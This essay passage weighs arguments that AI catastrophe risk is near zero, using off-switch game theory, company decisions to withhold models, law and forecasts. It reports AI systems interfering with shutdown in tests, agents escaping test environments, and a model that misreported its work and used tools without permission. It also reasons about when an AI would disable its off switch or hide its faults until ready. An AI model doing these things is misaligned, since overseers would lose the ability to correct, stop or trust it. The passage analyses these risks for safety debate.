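Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all its behaviour. If a model did, the report considers Anthropic's safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The report doesn't give percentages for these phrases, but if they mean 2 percent and 60 percent, the chance that a model has hidden misalignment and the safeguards fail is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. For the risk of catastrophe to be as low as 0.01 percent, such a model would usually have to be unable to cause one even if it tried.

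Part of the remaining problem is ordinary engineering. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions a gap in the company's misuse filters that went unnoticed for eleven months and that better procedures could presumably have caught sooner. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that if safety mainly requires care and operational excellence, Anthropic could plausibly achieve it, but if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for everyone. LeCun's near-zero estimate requires the first case to be almost certain.

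Weak safeguards may be enough to control a limited AI, but that is no reason to trust them with a more capable one. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If the risk is low because the models are limited, a near-zero estimate for later decades needs evidence that safeguards will improve before those limits disappear.

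## Would people stop a dangerous system in time?

An AI that seeks power and gets past its designers' safeguards might still do little harm if people stop it in time. Many sceptics count on this, though they expect it to happen in different ways.

Some expect people to switch a dangerous system off. In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Others, like LeCun, expect developers to hold a dangerous system back: "we won't deploy them". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is far more worried than LeCun, believes it is possible to build AI safely, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Still others trust institutions. President Trump has rejected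 calls for more regulation because, in Hong's paraphrase, "existing criminal and civil law can handle AI concerns".

### Four links in a chain

All of these rescues require that somebody notices the danger, that somebody is able to stop the system, that the people who can stop it are willing to, and that everyone else with a comparable system does the same. If any one of these conditions fails, that can be enough for a catastrophe, whereas independent barriers would all have to fail.

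If each link holds 95 percent of the time and the links are independent, all four hold 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). At 99 percent each, all four hold 96 percent of the time. For all four to hold 99.99 percent of the time, each must hold 99.9975 percent of the time, which means failing only once in 40,000 times.

The chain is more reliable if its links tend to fail together, because the failures overlap. But even if all four always failed together, the chain would hold only 95 percent of the time, because it can't be more reliable than its weakest link.

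The chain matters only if somebody builds an AI that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives that a 10 percent chance can estimate the total risk at below 1 percent if they think each link holds about 97.4 percent of the time, which is reasonable to believe. To get below 0.01 percent, the same person has to think each link holds 99.975 percent of the time.

People can notice a danger fairly easily while it shows up in tests. This gets harder if capable agents learn to reason covertly. Many safety researchers expect that to happen, according to the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Some dangers also build gradually, with no obvious moment of alarm. If companies hand decisions to AI one at a time to save money, no single step looks like a catastrophe, and people may not realize when they pass the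 last point at which they could turn back.

### The off-switch game

Cutting the power is simple enough for most of today's commercial models, which run in data centres that people own and can shut down. Even then there are ordinary obstacles. Hadfield-Menell's slide deck *The Off Switch* lists the expense of turning a system off and the difficulty of telling whether shutdown is necessary. A company whose AI schedules operations for hundreds of hospitals would hesitate to switch it off on a suspicion. The slides class the possibility that the system will act to prevent the shutdown as an "extraordinary" engineering challenge.

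The off-switch game is a mathematical model of when a machine would have reason to do that. In one example, a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner if the owner would be glad to see them go, and −10 if the box contains treasured letters. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the owner, but it doesn't know which is the case.

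The robot has three options. It can disable its off switch and throw the box out at once. It can announce the plan and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. If the robot is off, the papers stay where they are, which is worth 0.

Let p be the robot's probability that the owner would be glad. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Waiting is worth 10p if the owner never makes a mistake, because the owner would stop a bad plan. Waiting is therefore better by 10(1 − p), which falls to zero as the robot becomes certain that the owner would be glad.

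Real owners make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time regardless of what is in the box, waiting is worth 10(p − 0.05).

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

In the last column, the robot does better by waiting when it is 60 or 90 percent confident and worse when it is 99 percent confident, with the change coming at 95 percent. In this example, the robot gains from leaving the switch alone only while it is more likely than the owner to be wrong.

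Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general result. A robot that shares the human's goals never does worse by letting a perfectly rational human decide whether to switch it off, whatever it believes about its plan. If it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad, it does strictly better, because the human's decision shows which. They also give a case where the robot should not defer: it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the toddler an off switch, since the car knows what it is supposed to do.

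This partly supports the sceptics. It shows that a machine can have a reason to accept shutdown without being programmed to obey, and it gives engineers something to aim for. But the machine has that reason only if its objective is to do what people want and it is uncertain what that is. Russell's coffee robot has no such reason because it is certain of its goal, so a human's attempt to switch it off tells it nothing new about what it should do.

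The toddler case also raises a concern about superintelligence, which might stand to adults roughly as the car stands to the toddler. It would be right to think that people make more mistakes than it does on most questions. The incentive to defer is therefore likely to be weakest in the systems that people would most need to be able to switch off, unless those systems stay unsure about human values even when they are sure about everything else. That may be possible, since a system can know physics without knowing what people value.

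Later work has found more conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must be uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot would ask permission so often that it would be useless, and companies don't sell useless robots. Commercial pressure therefore favours more confident robots.

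*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. The AI may then have reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational, because a rational person who lacks an important fact can still stop a good plan. Obvious remedies can also backfire, and in some cases the AI defers less when the human knows more. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions another gap, which the game's inventors noticed themselves. If the AI can learn what people want in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch and learn this before deciding what to do.

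The philosopher Elliott Thornley models an agent that may not want what people want, and that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop anyone from pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents the theorem as showing that, given a few assumptions about its preferences, an agent will reliably stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers some future in which it keeps running to some future in which it is shut down. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. The theorem would not apply to an agent that strongly disliked tampering, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether the theorem shows that shutdown is catastrophically difficult. Thornley has also proposed building an agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that it has no reason to give anything up to stay on.

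Nobody has shown that developers can reliably train such preferences into a powerful system. In tests, some current models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. For now this matters little, because people can switch off the machines the models run on. It would matter more with a more capable system that had copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control, and for such a system 99.9975 percent looks far from achievable.

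### Two companies that held back

Developers don't need to switch off dangerous systems that they never deploy. The claim that "we won't deploy them" was mostly a prediction until recently, but it can now be tested against two cases from 2026.

OpenAI had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the release after internal tests. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The company confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves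 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This is real evidence for LeCun's view. Researchers noticed a problem, and their company, which had the power to act on it, gave up a finished product. But OpenAI sacrificed less than it might have. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as unsafe, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons to give it up. It also had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by 19 November, when the blogger Zvi (2026) mentioned early user reactions in *AI #195*. A harder test would be a model that customers love, that earns billions and that worries only some of the company's researchers.

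Zeff called the decision a rare case. The public hears about the models that companies shelve but seldom learns how many they released despite similar doubts, so one example doesn't show how often such doubts stop a release. OpenAI had also already built GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse and from accidents among customers, but a system that could escape from its developer might do so before any release.

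Anthropic stopped at an earlier stage. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

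He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic had stopped one training run, but its research continued.

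The 2 to 3 days are a fair measure of how much the delay slows the race, but Anthropic didn't say slowing the race was its main purpose. If the company spends six weeks making its weights hard to steal, that work helps no matter when dangerous capabilities arrive. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader there asked whether Anthropic might simply be between training runs. Another replied that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a large sacrifice to make just to fake a pause.

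Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects that keeping to this wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants governments to impose would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

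The mathematician Olle Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the promise of 14 days to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

Neither company thought it had a system that could destroy humanity, so the two cases can't show what a company would do with one. They do show that companies will accept moderate losses in response to moderate dangers. Sceptics can reasonably infer that companies would accept larger losses if the danger were greater, but they would also have more to lose by stopping. An AI close to superintelligence would be the most valuable product in history, and its developer would know that a rival was a few months behind.

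### When a rival keeps going

Even a company that cares only about human survival may decide not to stop. One LessWrong commenter explained why with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. Dropping out alone would raise the risk from 20 percent to 40 percent, so it carries on, although it considers the risk appalling.

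Its rival may think the same way, since most people believe they are more careful than their competitors. Suppose also that the risk would be 2 percent if both stopped. Each company should then stop if its rival stops, because that lowers the risk from 20 percent to 2, and continue if its rival continues. Both stopping and both continuing are stable outcomes, and the companies reach the better one only if each can be confident that the other has really stopped.

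People can't currently be confident that they would stop a dangerous system in time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The argument that "we won't deploy them" depends on these employees, and they were saying that good intentions within a single company might not be enough.

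Amodei thinks competition can also spread caution. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It is plausible for practices that are a small burden compared with losing a good researcher, such as publishing a risk report, and less plausible for giving up a lead over competitors.

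The time available is short. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leading company finds its newest system too dangerous to use and stops, others will probably have a similar one within a year. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Amodei supports cooperation with China on safety and welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, but he considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others built carelessly.

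A dangerous system is even harder to stop if its developer has published its weights. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies or switch them off. If a single copy could cause a catastrophe, everyone who had one would need to refrain from using it that way. If 1,000 people were capable of doing so and each independently had a 99.9 percent chance of refraining, the chance that they all would is about 37 percent.

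Sceptics can reply that open models trail the best closed ones, so by the time a dangerous model is free to download, defenders will have a stronger one. That lead helps against many kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, if defenders act quickly. It helps less against biological weapons, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a better AI doesn't immediately produce a vaccine for everyone.

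### The case for trusting institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case that society will cope. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They reject the view of AI as a separate species, or as a highly autonomous being that may become superintelligent. Some readers took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, a misreading that Narayanan and Kapoor corrected in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

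Their argument depends on people taking longer to adopt a technology than to invent it. A model can improve in months, but a hospital or an electricity company takes years to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its insurers. Organisations also try a new system on small jobs before they trust it with large ones. A system that misunderstands or exceeds its instructions will probably do so while booking meetings, long before anyone lets it run a power grid. At each stage people can limit the system's access, monitor it, audit it and keep a way to shut it down. They don't have to foresee the whole problem, because slow adoption gives them time to correct mistakes.

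This addresses one weakness of the chain. Its four links describe a single emergency, in which people either act in time or don't. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will instead face thousands of small failures, and can miss many of them without disaster.

Liability gives companies another reason to prevent damage from their AI, because they know they will have to pay for it. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when he spoke to CBS, wanted governments to hold AI companies to existing laws before writing new ones. He suspected that the companies warning of doom hoped to escape existing laws: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He also said that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

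History gives this view some support, because people have prevented the worst harm from other dangerous technologies. The aviation industry learned from crashes like those of the Comet, and regulators can ground an aircraft that looks unsafe. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and the country had closed all its nuclear power plants by 1990. Governments have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, despite decades of hostility, which would have surprised many experts in the 1950s.

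Narayanan and Kapoor describe the course of events they consider most likely but give no probability of catastrophe, so they have not made a near-zero estimate. Slow adoption could be the most likely outcome and still have a one-in-twenty chance of not happening.

The most serious objection is that the companies that build AI adopt it almost at once. They can let a new model write code or run experiments without the approvals a hospital would need. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a much more powerful system could appear inside a company while the rest of the economy is still learning to use the last one. Slow adoption elsewhere would then limit AI's benefits more than its dangers. The critique *AI is not normal technology* makes the related point that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it won't necessarily continue to behave like earlier technologies.

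Institutions are slow, too. Amodei (2026) argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Slow adoption can protect people only if it takes longer than institutions need to respond.

Liability deters small disasters much better than large ones. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules. At that value, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, or 80,000 times the value of a company worth $1 trillion. Such a company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to avoid extinction than to avoid any other accident that would bankrupt it. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, either. Liability can still help indirectly, since a company that fixes the causes of small accidents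 may prevent a large one.

### Warnings that people explain away

Much of the optimistic case depends on near-misses. An AI capable of taking over the world will presumably have weaker predecessors with similar faults, and some of them will fail in alarming but survivable ways. People who have seen an AI try to seize control of a company are likely to become much stricter about AI.

If n serious near-misses occur before the first system that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability c of making people fix the underlying problem, the chance that none of them does is (1 − c)ⁿ. If c is 50 percent, that chance is 12.5 percent after three near-misses, 0.8 percent after seven and 0.006 percent after fourteen. A sceptic who expects many warnings can therefore reach a very low estimate without assuming that people are especially wise.

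But the responses, like the barriers, can all fail for the same reason. A society that has explained away five warnings has probably found an explanation it likes and will use it for the sixth. If there is a 10 percent chance that a society explains away every warning this way, the risk that it never fixes the problem is at least 10 percent, however many warnings it gets.

Even in aviation, a regulator has let a dangerous system stay in use after a warning. In October 2018, faulty sensor data led an automatic system on a Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the American aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second one crashed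 in Ethiopia for the same reason, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

The regulator had noticed the danger and had the legal power to stop the flights, but it was not willing to until the second crash. Optimists can point out that it did act in the end and that the aircraft flies safely today, but as with the Comet, acting sooner would have prevented the second crash.

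The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were the closest thing to such a warning for AI, and people disagree about what went wrong. Many safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment. LeCun blamed insecure test environments, and Kapoor and Narayanan place their own view between those of the safety and cybersecurity communities. They all want changes, but different ones. If the fault lies in what the agents learned to pursue, a company that only repairs its test environments will leave that fault in place, and may feel safer because of the repairs.

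A near-miss also has to come from an AI that is too weak to succeed or too clumsy to hide. A system that could succeed would have a reason to wait until it was ready. The number of warnings therefore depends on how long AI misbehaves seriously while people can still catch it. That could be many years if progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, or a few months if AI research speeds up sharply. A few months would leave time for one or two warnings and hardly any time to legislate.

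### What current law can stop

The United States has no general federal law on advanced AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation in Congress has largely stalled, though that may change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The states have acted first, and politicians in Washington are still arguing about whether a federal law should override state laws.

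California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

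These laws should strengthen the first link, because more people will learn of an incident, and sooner. A company that breaks its published promises also risks a fine and a scandal. But neither California nor New York requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model. If a company reports that its new system is dangerous and continues anyway, the main penalties under these laws come afterwards.

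The European Union can do more. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of losing access to several hundred million customers could make a company fix a faulty product.

But the Commission's powers only cover the European market. An American or Chinese company could give up its European customers and continue elsewhere. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far this exemption covers powerful models that a company uses only internally. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw an open-weight model, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

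Amodei now proposes that the American government should be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports the idea but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because the science of measuring such risks is immature. No American official has a general power to do this today, so stopping a dangerous system inside an American company would depend mainly on the company.

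## Is dangerous AI too far off to plan for?

The gaps in American law would hardly matter today if nobody could build a dangerous AI for another century. Many sceptics believe something like this, but they make three different claims:

- Dangerous AI is decades or centuries away.
- Present methods can't produce it.
- Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, is an incoherent idea.

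If superintelligence is incoherent, it will never threaten anyone. A long wait or a wrong turn in research only postpones the danger.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of the first claim comes from Andrew Ng, who worked on AI at Google before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, and that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he adds, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He was still using the comparison at Stanford in 2017 (Stanford GSB).

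When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng used machine translation as an example. English-to-Chinese systems had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of that much. He concluded that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas.

This was a good reason in 2015 to think that human-level AI wasn't close. But it doesn't support an estimate of hundreds of years, because nobody can predict how long a new idea will take. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only two years later, and they first tested it on translation. Ng was also answering a question about sentient machines, and an AI could be dangerous without being sentient.

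### "Not soon" and "never"

Marcus's essay of 10 September 2026 shows how limited a claim about timing can be. Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He also doesn't think they are superintelligent yet, but says this is "presumably true eventually". His headline covers only the years before 2030.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on dates. Even a superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would need a way to kill every human, and he has never seen anyone explain well how it could. He thinks the best attempt is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he finds it unconvincing on this point. He also complains that the people who predict extinction know nothing about how wars work. His argument is a reasonable one for a lower estimate of extinction, since killing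 the last scattered survivors would be much harder than killing most people. It is less relevant to a permanent loss of control.

The step from "not soon" to "near zero" is easy to check. For any date t,

P(catastrophe by t) = P(dangerous AI by t) × P(catastrophe by t, given dangerous AI by t)

A sceptic might think that dangerous AI is a long way off and that it has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives.

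| Date | Chance that dangerous AI has arrived | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2050 | 20% | 2% |
| 2100 | 70% | 7% |

This person could honestly tell a television host not to worry about 2030 and still put the risk for the century at 7 percent. To get the risk for the century below 1 percent, they would have to lower either the chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2100 to under 10 percent or the chance that it then causes a catastrophe to under 1.4 percent. A long wait lowers neither chance unless it lasts beyond 2100 or people use the time to make AI safer.

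In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates what people who expect superintelligence soon claim about the direction of AI progress from what they claim about its speed and scale. Someone can reject their dates and still agree about where AI is heading.

### Language models as a dead end

LeCun's claim is about the method used to build AI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that training language models, or training on text alone, will never lead to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). The world model in his design would learn from data about the physical world, such as video. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), his favourite comparison is that a four-year-old has taken in more of the world than the largest chatbot.

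LeCun usually estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of data through the eyes alone. He assumes about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry about 2 megabytes a second. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

The calculation shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but it doesn't show that text is insufficient. Most visual data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. People blind from birth receive almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes and are as intelligent as anyone else. They can touch, hear and move things, though, so LeCun may still be right that a mind needs contact with the world.

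Even if he is right about language models, his claim barely supports a near-zero estimate, because he is trying to build the alternative himself. His company has raised more than $1 billion for it, according to Brown University (2026), and he told the Davos audience that it would be "the next AI revolution". Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that language models are a dead end and thinks that, if they are, other methods have a 20 percent chance of reaching human-level AI by 2050. That person must put the overall chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 19 percent or more.

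It has also become harder to say what counts as a language model, partly because leading models no longer learn from text alone. In 2012, Marcus called deep learning "a better ladder" that "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". More recently, a speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from the software around the models, such as loops and code interpreters, rather than from making the models bigger. If so, the sceptics were right about pure scaling, but companies sell the whole system, and that is what might become dangerous.

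### Superpowers and square circles

Pinker made a more fundamental objection in an essay that Scott Aaronson (2022) published on his blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, since a strategy that wins under one set of basketball rules may lose under another. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than a general superintelligence.

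The next month he compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that people have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the word "superpower" is useless for understanding any of them. He also listed superintelligence with miracles and square circles as things that people can define but never build.

Aaronson, a computer scientist, replied in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that the list mixes up contradictions, such as a square circle, with things that make sense but can't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. He saw nothing in logic or physics that would rule out a machine better than people at everything important, so he thought the only question was when it would arrive. He imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why one device should play music, do difficult calculations and order food. The sceptic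 would have been right that each job was hard, but one machine can now do them all.

Aaronson's main example was a computer simulation of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the real one. Pinker answered that Einstein was no genius outside physics, and that speed hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. Aaronson objected that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding good theories and would find them sooner.

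Pinker's better point was that science also has to wait for experiments. If thinking takes up a share f of the time a discovery needs, making the thinking k times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If scientists thought 1,000 times faster and thinking took up half of their research time, science would go about twice as fast. If thinking took up 90 percent, it would go about ten times as fast. Pinker was therefore right that thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold. But a tenfold increase would fit a century of discoveries into ten years, and mathematics and software hardly need to wait for laboratories.

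In 2026 Pinker repeated that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. People have the same limits, and they still dominate every other species. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that although progress must level off somewhere, nobody has a good reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability. AI may not pass that level, but anyone who gives a near-zero estimate has to be almost sure that it won't.

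The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly objects to the term "AI" because she says it lumps together unrelated technologies such as protein folding and face matching. She may be right about the term, but a collection of separate tools that beat people at hacking, persuasion, engineering and business would be superintelligent by the definition above, and could be just as dangerous as a single machine.

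### The record since 2022

In 2022, Pinker and Marcus had good evidence that language models made silly mistakes. Marcus found that the early GPT models couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander predicted that bigger models would get such things right, to which Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it."

GPT-4 solved the trophy problem the following year. According to Alexander, Pinker was by then pointing out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

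In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026, and the proof was in the checking language Lean a day later. One example doesn't show that AI can convert arbitrary proofs, but Marcus's prediction looks unlikely to hold until 2029.

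Aaronson had said the rest of the decade would show whether AI could produce original proofs, among other abilities. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

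AI has also improved quickly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, which is more than 16 times the earlier rate but still means it failed on most projects.

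Some of the doubts have held up. In July 2022 Pinker thought AI was "years if not decades" from driving better than people. Waymo has since found that its driverless cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so "years" was about right. But California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure.

Alexander also chose which of Pinker's predictions to list, and people who expect fast progress have made bad predictions too. Pinker notes that Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published *AI 2027*, and that 2027 was about six weeks away when he was writing. He acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought it would probably take longer.

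### What the models still do badly

The best current evidence for the sceptics comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

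Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Graded against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in useful work.

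Other tests of AI research have had similar results, with some signs of change. Prime Intellect had models compete to improve a training run without internet access. Some did far better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested how fast models could get a small image classifier to train. Two older models mostly made marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

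Mathematics may suit current AI because a computer can check a finished proof, so thousands of agents can try different approaches and keep whatever works. There is no automatic check for whether a research finding is important. This unevenness is roughly what we would expect on Pinker's view of intelligence, and it is a good reason to doubt that AI will take over AI research within months. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could be dangerous by 2050, because the freelance results show how fast a weakness can shrink, and an AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous.

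### When forecasters expect it

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 date is a company target, not a forecast. At Davos, Hassabis estimated that human-level AI was five to ten years away.

An outside panel was more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results.

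Even the cautious dates give little support to a near-zero estimate. Someone who gives an 80 percent chance that such AI arrives this century, and accepts 2050 as the median date if it does, must put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 40 percent. For the risk of catastrophe by 2050 to be below the 0.01 percent in the lists, the chance that an AI arriving by then causes a catastrophe by that date must be below one in 4,000. If arrival by 2050 were certain, the limit would be one in 10,000. The possible delay changes the limit by a factor of 2.5, and the rest of the near-zero estimate has to come from confidence that AI will be safe.

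### Would early work be wasted?

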